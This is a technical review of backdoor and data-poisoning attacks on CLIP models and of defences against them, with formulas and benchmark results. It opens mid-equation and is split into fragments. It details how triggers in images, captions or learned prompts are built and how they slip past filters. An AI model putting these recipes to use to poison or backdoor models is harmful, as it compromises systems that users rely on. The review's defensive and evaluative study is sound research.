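\Delta L_{\text{bd}}\le-\eta\,\langle g_{\text{bd}},g_{\text{ft}}\rangle+\tfrac12\,\kappa_{\text{bd}}\,\eta^2\lVert g_{\text{ft}}\rVert^2 .
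$$

When the inner product is positive and $\eta\le 2\langle g_{\text{bd}},g_{\text{ft}}\rangle/(\kappa_{\text{bd}}\lVert g_{\text{ft}}\rVert^2)$, the right-hand side is at most zero, so the step does not weaken the backdoor.

The theorem is mathematically sound, but it falls well short of guaranteeing that the backdoor persists. It covers a single small step that begins and ends in a region where $L_{\text{ALIGN}}$ is low, whereas the CleanCLIP run in the experiments takes about 15,600 steps. Liang, Jing and colleagues say that $L_{\text{ALIGN}}$ and $L_{\text{EWC}}$ keep the model inside the region, but the defender does not train with those terms. The theorem also uses CLIP's usual loss as the clean loss, without the within-modality term that makes CleanCLIP work.

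The inequality also bounds a loss rather than the attack success rate (ASR), although the abstract describes it as a "non-increasing upper bound on attack success rates". ASR depends on whether the model ranks "banana" first among 1,000 classes, which a change in average loss does not determine. Read literally, an upper bound on ASR that never rises would favour the defender.

The measurements give the theorem modest support. In the region where its conditions hold, the average cosine between clean and backdoor gradients was 0.035, an angle of about 88 degrees, and the cosine was positive in 75% of batches, rising to 92% after CleanCLIP. For dual-embedding BadCLIP, the average cosine was slightly negative and only 42% of batches had a positive one, yet the attack kept a success rate of 89.60% after CleanCLIP. Aligned gradients may help a backdoor survive, but they are evidently not necessary.

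### Triggers in the text: ToxicTextCLIP

Unlike these attacks, which all put the trigger in the image, *ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) puts it in the text. The attacker can add some image-text pairs to web data but has no access to the victim's model or training, and uses a public CLIP model in its place to prepare captions.

They study two kinds of attack. In the first, the attacker gives one chosen picture many captions about another class, as Carlini and Terzis did in their attack without a trigger. In the second, a word or sentence in a search query makes CLIP return pictures of a target class, which was boats in their tests. The attacker pairs real pictures of boats with captions about other things and adds the trigger phrase to each caption. These captions then have the phrase in common, and it serves the same purpose as the checkerboard.

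Earlier attacks used any caption that mentioned the target class. Yao and colleagues point out that such captions are often mostly about something else. In one of their examples, a caption for "refrigerator" is mainly about a girl leaning on one. Their method therefore selects captions whose background also suits the class, then generates more of them.

To pick out the background of a caption, the method deletes various small sets of words and compares what remains. Let $S$ be a shortened caption, $x$ the picture and $Z_B$ the average text embedding of phrases such as "a photo of a refrigerator". The chosen background is

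$$
S^{*}=\arg\max_S\big[\mathrm{sim}(g(S),f(x))-\mathrm{sim}(g(S),Z_B)\big],
$$

which is the remainder that describes the picture well while mentioning the class as little as possible. The method then ranks the original captions by how close $S^{*}$ lies to $Z_B$. A caption that puts the refrigerator in a kitchen beside dish cabinets scores well, because kitchens suggest refrigerators even when the word itself is gone.

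Many classes have too few good captions. In a collection of a million image-caption pairs, over half of ImageNet's classes had fewer than 30. A second component generates more by mixing some of the image's embedding into the caption's embedding and decoding the result into new sentences with a small language model. It keeps the sentences that differ most from one another. The generated captions are also more fluent than the web text they replace, with an average perplexity of 409 compared with 755 (lower means a language model finds the text easier to predict).

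Yao and colleagues trained the victim models, ResNet-50 CLIPs, on a million pairs each from Conceptual Captions and YFCC, a noisier collection. The table gives the Conceptual Captions results. For the single-picture attack, ASR is the share of chosen pictures that the model misclassifies as the attacker intended. For the backdoors, Hit@1 measures how often a target-class picture ranks first for a triggered query. Without an attack, Hit@1 was 0.38%.

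| Attack | No defence (%) | RoCLIP (%) | CleanCLIP (%) | SafeCLIP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single picture (ASR) | 95.83 | 70.83 | 75.00 | 64.17 |
| Word trigger (Hit@1) | 92.66 | 48.21 | 90.66 | 29.72 |
| Sentence trigger (Hit@1) | 98.68 | 91.15 | 86.63 | 60.96 |

Two of the three defences substantially weaken the word trigger, although the abstract describes all three as bypassed. SafeCLIP, which separates safe from risky pairs during training, cuts the trigger's success rate by more than two thirds, and RoCLIP, which matches pictures with other captions, cuts it by about half. On YFCC, the rate falls from 70.62% to 23.51% under SafeCLIP and 25.87% under RoCLIP. The abstract's description is close to accurate for CleanCLIP, which hardly affects the word trigger. Even under the two stronger defences, a backdoor that works a quarter of the time is still a serious problem. The table of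 defence results omits clean accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the defences reduce it.

The single-picture results rest on only 24 pictures. The 95.83% is 23 of them, and the 62.50% for mmPoison, the rival attack, is 15, a difference large enough to take seriously. The contributions of the two components are much less certain, because removing either one still leaves 20 or 21 successes, and the text and the table differ on which removal gives which count. SafeCLIP's 64.17% does not match any whole number of pictures out of 24, so it may be an average over several runs or a misprint.

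For the backdoors, the carefully written captions matter less than the trigger. A baseline that attached the trigger word to randomly chosen captions reached a Hit@1 of 72.13%, and 66.65% after CleanCLIP. A boat appeared among the first ten results in 98.44% of cases. CLIP's text encoder evidently learns such a shortcut easily, and CleanCLIP's within-text loss does not remove it the way the within-image loss removes a checkerboard trigger.

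Yao and colleagues also tested ONION, a filter that uses a language model to remove words that are unlikely in context. It caught about 3.2% of the captions with the sentence trigger, a polite request for high-quality results. They don't report testing it on the word trigger, "zx", a meaningless string of the kind ONION is designed to remove.

A text trigger also changes who has to activate the backdoor. An attacker can upload a picture with a patch on it, but someone else usually writes the query. A nonsense word will seldom appear in a query unless the attacker writes the query or controls software that adds text to it, but an ordinary user might type a polite request for good results.

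## Defences built for CLIP and their results

Dual-embedding BadCLIP still succeeds almost 90% of the time against CleanCLIP. Four defences from 2025 and 2026 reduce that rate to below 4%, according to the teams that built them. CASCADE, from *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), filters the training data. *Neural Antidote* (Kong, Fang and colleagues, 2025) leaves the poisoned encoders unchanged and learns new text prompts to go with them. *InverTune* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the trigger and retrains the neurons that respond to it. CLIPGuard, from *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP*, paints over suspicious parts of each picture before CLIP encodes it.

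The table gives each team's own results against dual-embedding BadCLIP. ASR here is the share of triggered test pictures that the model assigns to the target class.

| Defence | Test pictures | ASR before (%) | ASR after (%) | Clean accuracy before (%) | Clean accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASCADE | ImageNet | 98.85 | 0.26 | 58.60 | 57.41 |
| Class-wise prompt tuning | ImageNet | 98.81 | 0.54 | 58.72 | 59.18 |
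| InverTune | ImageNet | 98.36 | 0.49 | 58.32 | 55.25 |
| CLIPGuard | Ten ImageNet classes | 98.80 | 2.13 | 58.60 | 55.34 |
| CLIPGuard | STL10 | 98.23 | 3.34 | 88.60 | 81.67 |

The reference lists of all four papers confirm that the "BadCLIP" they tested is the attack by Liang, Zhu and colleagues. Kong and colleagues also cite Prompt BadCLIP, as do Sun and colleagues, but only as related work. None of the four teams tested BadCLIP++ or an attack triggered by an ordinary visual concept.

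### Screening the training data

A defender who controls the training set can try to keep the model from learning from poisoned image-caption pairs. RoCLIP, SafeCLIP and CASCADE all do this by exploiting the mismatch between a poisoned image and its caption.

RoCLIP, which Wenhan Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman introduced in 2023, changes the caption paired with each picture during training. The defender keeps a large random pool of captions and pairs each picture with the most similar one. A patched photograph of a dog is then usually paired with a caption about some other dog, so the model never learns to associate the patch with bananas. This works only if the picture's embedding still reflects the dog. An optimised patch pulls the embedding towards bananas before any poisoning, so the nearest caption may well be about bananas too. In tests by Chen and colleagues, RoCLIP reduced the ASR of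 dual-embedding BadCLIP to 47.20%, but clean accuracy fell from 58.60% to 49.18%.

SafeCLIP, by the same three researchers, first trains the image encoder on pictures alone and the text encoder on captions alone, so false pairs have no effect at this stage. It then sorts the pairs into a safe group and a risky group by how well picture and caption match, and applies CLIP's usual loss only to the safe group. Chen and colleagues measured this sorting by AUROC, the probability that a random poisoned pair is ranked as more suspicious than a random clean one. SafeCLIP scored 0.72 against dual-embedding BadCLIP, where guessing would score 0.5. It was the slowest defence they timed, at more than 41 hours.

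CASCADE needs the training set, a clean pretrained CLIP and part of an image-captioning model. A plain similarity score between picture and caption is a poor filter because some clean captions also fit their pictures badly. CASCADE therefore compares each caption with what a captioning model would have written. Let $G$ be the part of the captioning model that turns an image embedding into a text embedding. The score for a pair $(x,t)$ is

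$$
\Delta(x,t)=\big|\,\mathrm{sim}(f(x),G(f(x)))-\mathrm{sim}(f(x),g(t))\,\big|.
$$

The first term measures how well the picture fits a caption made for it, and the second measures how well the picture fits its original caption. A street scene with a caption about bananas gets a large score.

CASCADE fits three bell curves to the scores of all pairs. It accepts as clean the pairs that belong to the lowest curve with a probability above 0.8, and takes the 100 pairs with the largest scores as a reference set of poisoned examples. The rest stay undecided and go to a second stage, which looks only at the captions. Poisoned captions all describe the same target class, so their embeddings lie close together. With $t_1,\dots,t_q$ for the reference captions, the distance of a caption $t$ from them is

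$$
A(t)=1-\frac1q\sum_{i=1}^{q}\mathrm{sim}(g(t),g(t_i)).
$$

Each reference caption gets a distance $\alpha_i$ in the same way, measured against the other $q-1$. The undecided caption then gets a p-value,

$$
p=\frac{1+\#\{i:\alpha_i\ge A(t)\}}{q+1},
$$

and CASCADE accepts the pair as clean if $p\le\epsilon$. With 100 reference captions and $\epsilon=0.05$, this happens when at most four of them lie as far from the others as the new caption does.

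This procedure, called conformal testing, guarantees that a poisoned pair passes the second stage with a probability of at most $\epsilon$, provided that the reference captions and the poisoned caption under test are random draws from the same distribution. CASCADE chooses reference pairs because they are extreme, so this condition doesn't strictly hold, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that it holds approximately because 92% to 98% of the reference pairs are poisoned. But a reference set made up almost entirely of poisoned pairs can still be unrepresentative of poisoned pairs in general, for example if it contains only the most blatant mismatches.

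Chen and colleagues tested nine attacks, each with 0.5% of the data poisoned. On average, the attack success rate fell from 80.37% to 0.12%, while clean accuracy fell from 58.90% to 58.17%. The accuracy loss was larger on six datasets other than ImageNet, where the filtered model averaged 66.1%, compared with 72.0% for the original CLIP.

Dual-embedding BadCLIP was the hardest of the nine attacks to detect. To catch every poisoned pair, CASCADE would have to discard 15.44% of the clean ones, compared with an average of 5.79% across all nine attacks. DAO, the older outlier detector, would have to discard only 8.68%, but the model trained after DAO's filtering had an ASR of 11.62%, compared with 0.26% after CASCADE's.

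One ablation result is hard to reconcile with that 0.26%. A model trained only on the pairs the first stage accepts had an ASR of 89.27%, so those pairs must include enough poisoned ones to plant the backdoor. In the published algorithm, the second stage examines only the undecided pairs and adds those it clears to the accepted set. The poisoned pairs accepted in the first stage should therefore remain in the final training set. Extra clean data may dilute them, but Chen and colleagues don't explain how the ASR falls so far.

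Chen and colleagues' figures for rival defences also need some caution. They write that they re-implemented every defence under the same settings. But their ASRs for CleanCLIP, 17.13% against a fixed patch and 89.60% against dual-embedding BadCLIP, match the 2024 attack paper to the second decimal, although that paper used a poisoning rate of 0.3%. Their InverTune figures match Sun and colleagues' own on four of the five attacks both teams tested it against, even though Sun and colleagues used "mushroom" as the target and Chen and colleagues used "banana".

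CASCADE relies on poisoned captions fitting their pictures badly and resembling one another, and assumes nothing about the shape of the trigger. Chen and colleagues built three attacks to weaken these signals. All three add faint noise that moves pictures towards the target class, and two also use more varied captions. The ASR was between 78.69% and 90.26% without a defence, and between 8.49% and 11.03% after filtering. In all three attacks, the false caption described only the target class. The merged captions of BadCLIP++ would be a harder test because they fit their pictures better and resemble one another less.

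### Testing or retraining a released model

DECREE, which Feng, Tao and colleagues published in 2023, needs only the image encoder and some unlabelled pictures, so it can check a downloaded model when the training pairs aren't available to filter. It treats an encoder as backdoored if adding a small pattern to unrelated pictures is enough to give them similar embeddings. It therefore assumes a compact trigger that overrides the rest of the picture. DECREE detects backdoors but does not remove them. In tests by Liang, Jing and colleagues, it missed 90% of the BadCLIP++ models.

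CleanerCLIP, by Xun, Liang and colleagues (2024), repairs the model by extending CleanCLIP's fine-tuning with captions in which some details have been deliberately changed, so that the model has to learn finer differences in meaning. This is meant to break the link between the trigger and the target's description, on the assumption that this link is cruder than those CLIP learns from clean data. Its results vary widely between studies and image encoders. Against dual-embedding BadCLIP on a ResNet-50, Sun and colleagues measured an ASR of 21.16%, while Liang, Jing and colleagues measured 1.61%. On three other image encoders, Sun and colleagues measured ASRs from 3.25% to 64.60%.

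### Class-wise prompt tuning

Kong and colleagues start from a plot of image embeddings in a model poisoned with dual-embedding BadCLIP. Pictures with the patch fall in the region that the model labels "banana", but they form a separate cluster some distance from photographs of real bananas. In zero-shot classification, the text embeddings set the boundaries between classes, so a better text embedding for "banana" could exclude the patched pictures and keep the real bananas without changing the image encoder.

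The defender needs the model, a fixed list of classes and a few labelled clean pictures of each class (16 in the main experiment). The method gives each class its own prompt, in which learned vectors (four by default) replace the words "a photo of a". Training alternates between imitating the trigger and adjusting the prompts.

To imitate the trigger, the method takes a clean picture $x$ with true class $y$ and guesses a target $y'$, the wrong class that the model finds most similar to the picture. It then looks for a small change $\delta$ to the pixels that minimises

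$$
\mathrm{sim}(f(x+\delta),f(x))-\mathrm{sim}(f(x+\delta),f(x^{+})),
$$

where $x^{+}$ is a real picture of class $y'$. This pushes the embedding away from the original picture and towards the guessed class. The method doesn't have to find the attacker's target, because the guess varies from picture to picture and the prompts learn to guard many classes. Kong and colleagues expect the altered pictures to resemble triggered ones because a backdoor gives any such search an easy shortcut to follow.

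The defence then trains the prompts on clean and altered pictures together. One loss raises the probability of the correct class for both, and another makes the predictions for an altered picture resemble those for the original. A third, $-\log(1-p(y'\mid x+\delta))$, lowers the probability of the guessed class for the altered picture.

Kong and colleagues' defence lowered the average ASR over seven attacks from 85.17% to 0.39% and hardly changed clean accuracy. In the same comparison, dual-embedding BadCLIP still had an ASR of 94.44% after CleanCLIP. The results of Kong and colleagues' defence depend heavily on the choice of $x^{+}$. They use the picture of class $y'$ that is farthest from the picture being altered, which gave an ASR of 0.54%. The ASR was 7.61% with a random picture of that class and 24.71% with the closest one.

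Clean accuracy against dual-embedding BadCLIP rose slightly, from 58.72% to 59.18%, probably because the prompts learn from labelled ImageNet pictures and the test also uses ImageNet. CleanCLIP needs no labels, so the comparison of clean accuracy favours prompt tuning.

The main limitation is that the image encoder still contains the backdoor. The new prompts protect only a classifier that uses them with the classes they were trained for. A developer who trains a linear probe on the image features gets no protection, and dual-embedding BadCLIP works well in that setting. *Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) puts the learned vectors into the image encoder instead, to make its features harder for a trigger to shift.

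Class-wise prompt tuning also relies on the gap between patched pictures and real ones, which BadCLIP++ is designed to close. If it succeeds, a boundary that excludes the patched pictures would also exclude some real bananas. Kong and colleagues didn't test their defence against any attack designed to defeat it.

### InverTune

InverTune repairs the image encoder itself in three steps. Sun and colleagues assume the defender has the model's weights, a list of possible target classes and 50,000 clean ImageNet images, but no poisoned data and no knowledge of the target.

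1. **Find the target.** Train a single noise pattern that makes the model misclassify any picture it is added to, without specifying the wrong class. If $P_{\text{adv}}(y)$ and $P_{\text{clean}}(y)$ are the shares of pictures that the model assigns to class $y$ with and without the noise, the suspected target is the class with the largest increase, $\arg\max_y\,[P_{\text{adv}}(y)-P_{\text{clean}}(y)]$.
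2. **Reconstruct the trigger.** Search for a mask $m$ and a pattern $u$ such that the altered picture $\tilde x=m\odot u+(1-m)\odot x$ matches the suspected target's caption. Other terms in the loss keep $\tilde x$ close to $x$, both in its embedding and to the eye, and keep the mask small.
3. **Retrain selectively.** Find the layers and neurons whose activity changes most when the reconstructed trigger is present. Update only those neurons, so that they respond to $\tilde x$ as they do to $x$, while a second loss preserves the original similarities between clean pictures and captions.

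The first step works because a backdoor is the easiest way to push a picture into the wrong class. In the model poisoned with dual-embedding BadCLIP, the noise raised the share of pictures labelled "mushroom", the attacker's target, by 97.23 percentage points. The next largest increase was 2.13 points, for "agaric", another fungus. The margin was much smaller for some other attacks. With WaNet, which warps the whole image, "mushroom" gained 26.38 points and "agaric" 25.99.

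Sun and colleagues also present a theorem that the noise becomes functionally equivalent to the trigger. The theorem assumes that moving an embedding along the backdoor's direction is the most efficient way to change the prediction, which is most of what needs proving. In the experiments, the noise identified the target class but was a poor substitute for the trigger. Using the noise in the third step reduced the ASR only to 54.33%, compared with 0.49% when the reconstructed trigger was used.

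The abstract states that InverTune reduces the average ASR by 97.87% with a loss of 3.07% in clean accuracy. These figures are exactly the percentage-point drops in one experiment, dual-embedding BadCLIP on ImageNet. Averaged over all six attacks on ImageNet, ASR fell by 89.88 points and clean accuracy by about 2.6 points. The average ASR reduction is smaller mainly because the other attacks were weaker before the defence. After the defence, no attack had an ASR above 1.02% on ImageNet.

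The drop in clean accuracy from InverTune depends on the encoder. With vision transformers in place of the ResNet-50, InverTune still reduced the attack success rate of dual-embedding BadCLIP to below 0.2%, but clean accuracy fell from 66.78% to 59.80% on ViT-B/16 and from 60.97% to 54.83% on ViT-B/32. On a model without a backdoor, it lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

The later steps depend on the first step finding the right target. Sun and colleagues tested what happens when the later steps are given a wrong one. "Agaric" worked nearly as well as the true target, "mushroom", with an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.97%. The ASR was 49.38% with "maillot", which ranked third in the first step, and 78.88% with "bee", a class chosen at random. They argue that the 1,000 ImageNet classes are varied enough to include a close relative of almost any target. That is plausible for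 animals and household objects, but less so for a particular person or brand.

Two further attacks were designed to make the trigger hard to reconstruct. One partly succeeded, since the reconstructed trigger worked on only 63.51% of pictures, but the third step still reduced the ASR to 0.01%. These tests provide better evidence than is available for most defences, but neither attack was designed to cause an error in the first step, where errors do the most damage.

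InverTune assumes that the trigger is added to the image and can be imitated with a mask and a pattern. Its good results against WaNet show that the imitation doesn't have to be exact. A concept trigger, such as a dog that was already in the photograph, fits this assumption less well than WaNet does.

Sun and colleagues also found, as Kong and colleagues had, that pictures patched by dual-embedding BadCLIP form a separate cluster. At most 0.1% of the patched pictures lay nearest to real target pictures, despite the loss that draws them there. In an unpoisoned CLIP, the patched and unpatched versions overlap completely in a plot of pictures from ten classes, which suggests that the optimised patch does little on a clean model. The attack papers don't report this baseline.

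### Checking incoming pictures

Some users can reach CLIP only through an interface that returns embeddings, so they can't retrain it. *BDetCLIP* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2024), published in 2025 as *Test-Time Multimodal Backdoor Detection by Contrastive Prompting*, proposes a check that these users can run on each incoming picture. The defender needs the embeddings, a list of classes, a language model to write text about each class, and a few clean pictures to set a threshold.

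BDetCLIP compares two kinds of prompt. The first describes the class accurately, for example by noting that goldfish are usually bright orange or gold. The second names the class and then adds an irrelevant sentence, such as one about sunlight on a busy street. With $\bar g_y$ for the average embedding of the accurate descriptions of class $y$ and $r_y$ for the prompt with the irrelevant sentence, the score of a picture is

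$$
\Omega(x)=\sum_y\big[\mathrm{sim}(f(x),\bar g_y)-\mathrm{sim}(f(x),g(r_y))\big].
$$

A clean picture contains shapes and colours that the accurate descriptions mention, so changing the description changes the similarity. A patch tied to the word "banana" has no such content, so changing the description should change the similarity less. BDetCLIP flags a picture when $\Omega(x)$ is lower than it is for any clean picture used to set the threshold.

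BDetCLIP takes about three minutes to check 50,000 pictures, and its AUROC on the simpler attacks ranged from 0.896 to 0.993 in the main tests. Against dual-embedding BadCLIP, its AUROC was only 0.694, lower than the 0.794 of STRIP, an older method that overlays other pictures on the input. When Niu and colleagues first repaired the model with CleanCLIP, the AUROC rose to 0.909, although the attack still succeeded about 90% of the time. They report no ASR or clean accuracy after the defence, since BDetCLIP rejects pictures and leaves the model unchanged. Their tests also covered Prompt BadCLIP, with an AUROC of 0.977, but not BadCLIP++ or concept triggers.

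The weak result on dual-embedding BadCLIP is consistent with BDetCLIP's design, which relies on the trigger having no meaning beyond its link to the target's name. The dual-embedding attack ties its patch to real captions and photographs of bananas, so patched pictures probably respond to descriptions more like clean ones do. BadCLIP++ may go further, since its very low score in Liang, Jing and colleagues' test suggests that patched pictures had a higher $\Omega$ than clean ones. If so, the published rule would flag none of them.

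*Test-Time Poisoned Sample Detection by Exploiting Shallow Malicious Matching in Backdoored CLIP* (2026) uses a related signal. A clean picture lies close to its predicted caption and to other captions with the same meaning, while a poisoned picture matches mainly the attacker's specific caption. This method too assumes the backdoor is tied to particular wording.

CLIPGuard tries to remove the trigger so that CLIP can still classify the picture. It needs only the embeddings of images and texts. The method divides the picture into a grid, masks one cell at a time and measures how far the embedding moves. Cells that cause a large shift go to a segmentation model, which outlines the objects and patches in them. For each outlined region $s$, an inpainting program fills the area with plausible background to produce a new picture $\hat x_s$. The region's score is

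$$
\alpha\,\lVert f(\hat x_s)-f(x)\rVert+\frac{\beta}{k}\sum_{t\in T}\big[\mathrm{sim}(f(x),g(t))-\mathrm{sim}(f(\hat x_s),g(t))\big],
$$

where $T$ contains the $k$ captions that best match the original picture. A high score means that removing the region changes the embedding a great deal and weakens the current prediction. CLIPGuard keeps the inpainted version of any region that scores above a threshold.

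The method assumes a compact trigger that influences the embedding more than anything else in the image. But in a photograph of a dog, the dog also has a large influence, and removing it also weakens the prediction. The score can't be used, even in principle, to distinguish the trigger from the dog, which may be why clean accuracy on STL10 fell by seven points. A concept trigger would make this problem worse, because the defence would have to erase a real object. It is also unclear why repairing regions should stop a faint pattern blended over the whole image, yet the reported success rate of that attack on the ImageNet subset is only 5.92%.

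A more serious problem is that at least some of the ImageNet numbers seem to come from another experiment. The paper describes a test with ten easily distinguished classes and a ViT-B/16 encoder, but reports an accuracy of only 58.60% before any defence. Sun and colleagues measured 66.78% with the same type of encoder on all 1,000 classes, which should be far harder. For TrojVQA, the accuracy and ASR without a defence are identical to those Kong and colleagues report for a ResNet-50 on all of ImageNet. The CleanCLIP figures in the same row are identical to those Kong and colleagues report for a different attack, dual-embedding BadCLIP.

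This casts doubt on CLIPGuard's ImageNet row in the table above, and on the same paper's ImageNet results for CleanCLIP and CleanerCLIP against dual-embedding BadCLIP. The STL10 results don't show the same mismatch between accuracy and set-up, but their ASRs for CleanerCLIP and *Perturb and Recover* against this attack are identical to those for ImageNet.

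## Backdoors planted through prompt learning

In Prompt BadCLIP, Bai and colleagues plant the backdoor in a small network that produces the prompts, leaving both of CLIP's encoders as OpenAI released them. The trigger is noise too faint to see, and the attacker needs only 16 labelled pictures per class. Class-wise prompt tuning reverses this arrangement, protecting a poisoned image encoder by pairing it with clean prompts.

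### From fixed prompts to image-dependent ones

A zero-shot classifier is sensitive to the wording of its captions. In *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021) found that adding the word "a" before the class name raised accuracy by more than five percentage points on Caltech101, a dataset of mostly everyday objects. Finding good wording by hand takes a lot of trial and error, so their method, CoOp (Context Optimization), finds it by training instead.

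CLIP's text encoder converts each word of a caption into a vector before it does anything else. CoOp keeps the vectors $e_i$ for the name of class $i$ and replaces those for "a photo of a" with $M$ context vectors that can take any value. The prompt for class $i$ becomes

$$
t_i=\{v_1,\dots,v_M,e_i\}.
$$

Classification then works as before, by comparing $f(x)$ with each $g(t_i)$. Both encoders stay frozen, and training adjusts only the context vectors to lower $-\log p(y\mid x)$ on a few labelled pictures. Four context vectors contain 2,048 parameters, while the CLIP model has about 150 million. With 16 labelled pictures per class, CoOp beat hand-written prompts by around 15 percentage points on average over 11 datasets, and by more than 45 points on satellite images.

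These gains disappear on classes not seen in training. *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Yang et al., 2022) split the classes of each dataset in half, trained on one half and tested on both. CoOp averaged 82.69% accuracy on the classes it had seen but 63.22% on the others, where hand-written prompts reached 74.22%. The context vectors had adapted to the training classes and worked poorly with the names of other classes.

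Their remedy, CoCoOp (Conditional Context Optimization), lets the prompt depend on the picture. A small network $h_\theta$ with two layers reads the image vector and produces one extra vector, which CoCoOp adds to every context vector:

$$
v_m(x)=v_m+h_\theta(f(x)),\qquad t_i(x)=\{v_1(x),\dots,v_M(x),e_i\}.
$$

CoCoOp still trains only 34,816 parameters. Accuracy on unseen classes rose to 71.69%, while accuracy on seen classes fell to 80.47%. Hand-written prompts remained slightly better on unseen classes, though people had tuned their wording with all the classes in view. CoCoOp is also slow and needs a lot of memory, because the text encoder must process a new set of prompts for every picture. That gives a customer with modest hardware a reason to pay someone else to train it.

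CoCoOp also lets an attacker change the text vectors through the picture. Anything that changes the image vector also changes the prompts, and with them the text vectors used to choose between the classes. CoOp doesn't allow this because its text vectors are the same for every picture.

### How Prompt BadCLIP trains the noise and the network

The dishonest provider knows CLIP's weights, which are public, but may not have images of the customer's classes. The backdoor should therefore also work on classes, and even datasets, that were absent from training.

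Prompt BadCLIP uses a CoCoOp-style network to turn the image vector into context vectors. The resulting prompt is $t_i(x)$, and $\tilde p$ denotes the usual zero-shot probabilities, computed with these prompts instead of fixed captions.

The trigger is a single noise pattern $\delta$, which the attacker adds to any picture. It may change each colour value by at most 4 on a scale from 0 to 255. With $c^{*}$ for the target class, the two losses are

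$$
L_{\text{tri}}(\theta,\delta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[-\log\tilde p(y=c^{*}\mid x+\delta)\big],\qquad
L_{\text{cle}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[-\log\tilde p(y\mid x)\big].
$$

$L_{\text{tri}}$ falls when noisy pictures are classified as the target class, and $L_{\text{cle}}$ falls when clean pictures are classified correctly. The attack minimises the sum of the two. Training updates the network's weights $\theta$ using both losses, but updates the noise using only $L_{\text{tri}}$. The network therefore learns to react to the noise while the noise is adjusted to cause that reaction.

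Bai and colleagues found that training the noise and the network together from scratch gives a worse result, perhaps because the two losses change the network in conflicting ways. They therefore begin with a warm-up, training only the noise while the randomly initialised network stays fixed, and then train both. By then the noise already pushes pictures towards the target, so the network probably has less to learn for the attack and can classify clean pictures better.

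The ablation fits this explanation. The warm-up raised average clean accuracy on unseen classes from 67.80% to 69.86%, but it raised the attack success rate (ASR) on those classes only from 98.43% to 99.02%. On seen classes, the ASR was slightly lower with the warm-up (99.52%) than without it (99.64%). The warm-up therefore mainly keeps the model useful, and hence attractive to a customer.

### An example with two classes

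A made-up example shows why it helps the attacker to move the text vectors as well. Take the dog photograph again, with "dog" and "banana" as the only classes and a temperature of 0.01. With two classes, the probability of "banana" depends only on the difference between the similarities:

$$
\tilde p(\text{banana})=\frac{1}{1+e^{(s_{\text{dog}}-s_{\text{banana}})/0.01}}.
$$

The similarities in this table are invented for illustration and do not come from an experiment.

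| Situation | Similarity to "dog" | Similarity to "banana" | Probability of "banana" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean picture | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.03% |
| Noise moves the image vector only | 0.26 | 0.23 | 4.7% |
| Noise moves the image and text vectors | 0.25 | 0.29 | 98.2% |

In the second row, the noise has closed more than half of the gap, but CLIP still classifies the image as "dog" with about 95% confidence. In the third row, the network also generates different prompts in response to the changed image vector. These move the vector for "banana" towards the image vector and the vector for "dog" slightly away from it. As a result, the remaining 0.03 lead for "dog" becomes a 0.04 lead for "banana", which the low temperature turns into near certainty.

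Bai and colleagues looked for this effect in a trained model by feeding clean and noisy pictures to the two sides separately. Average similarity between the image and the target prompt was highest when both sides received the noisy picture. In a plot of ten ImageNet classes, the noisy pictures still formed separate groups by class, whereas ordinary backdoors tend to gather triggered pictures in one cluster. *CLIP-Inspector* likewise reports that the image vectors of clean and noisy pictures largely overlap in its own models, but that the network's outputs for noisy pictures collapse into a tight cluster. The network therefore amplifies a small change in the image vector into a large change in the text vectors.

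### Results on 11 datasets

The main experiments use the same 11 datasets and division into seen and unseen classes as CoCoOp, with 16 training images per seen class. The image encoder is a ViT-B/16. The target is the first class of each dataset, and ASR here is the share of noisy test images that the model assigns to that class. The results are averages over the 11 datasets.

| Method | Clean accuracy, seen (%) | Clean accuracy, unseen (%) | ASR, seen (%) | ASR, unseen (%) |
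|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with hand-written prompts | 69.34 | 74.22 | – | – |
| CoOp | 82.69 | 63.22 | – | – |
| CoCoOp | 80.47 | 71.69 | – | – |
| Backdoor with fixed prompts | 76.19 | 62.73 | 95.31 | 2.21 |
| Prompt BadCLIP | 79.55 | 69.86 | 99.52 | 99.02 |

In the tests on unseen classes, the images come from those classes, but the target class comes from the seen half of the dataset. The testers add the target's name to the list of unseen classes so that the model can choose it. The lowest ASR on any dataset was 98.70% for seen classes and 96.93% for unseen ones.

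The backdoor with fixed prompts is the most informative comparison. The attackers again trained noise and context vectors together, but used the same context vectors for every picture, as CoOp does. The attack still worked on seen classes, but it lowered clean accuracy to 6.5 points below CoOp's. On unseen classes it failed almost completely. Fixed text vectors can't change in response to the noise, so training has to set them in advance to make CLIP classify noisy pictures as the target. Training can do this only for the classes it includes, and the vectors no longer produce that result when the target is compared with other class names.

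Insisting on fixed prompts therefore does not keep a customer safe. The 95.31% applies to the classes in the training data, which are the only classes that matter to many customers.

Average clean accuracy hides a large drop on OxfordPets, a dataset of cat and dog breeds. On the half of the breeds not seen in training, Prompt BadCLIP scored 84.03%, compared with 97.69% for CoCoOp and 97.26% for hand-written prompts. This result accounts for about two thirds of the average gap between Prompt BadCLIP and CoCoOp on unseen classes, but Bai and colleagues don't discuss it. A customer who tried the free hand-written prompts on a few new breeds could easily notice that the paid product was worse.

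The drop on OxfordPets may be partly bad luck. Each of these figures is an average over three training runs, so one poor run can lower it a lot. *CLIP-Inspector* retrained the attack and reported 92.74% accuracy on the same unseen breeds, compared with 96.66% for a clean model. The two sets of results agree better on DTD, a dataset of textures, where accuracy on unseen classes fell by 6.6 points in the retraining and 6.2 points in the original. So the attack does seem to reduce accuracy on unseen classes, by an amount that varies with the dataset and the run.

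*CLIP-Inspector* repeated the attack and found success rates close to the original. Across ten of the 11 datasets, the average ASR was 99.04% on seen classes and 96.70% on unseen ones. The lowest result was 90.16%, on unseen textures. Few attacks on CLIP have had this kind of independent check.

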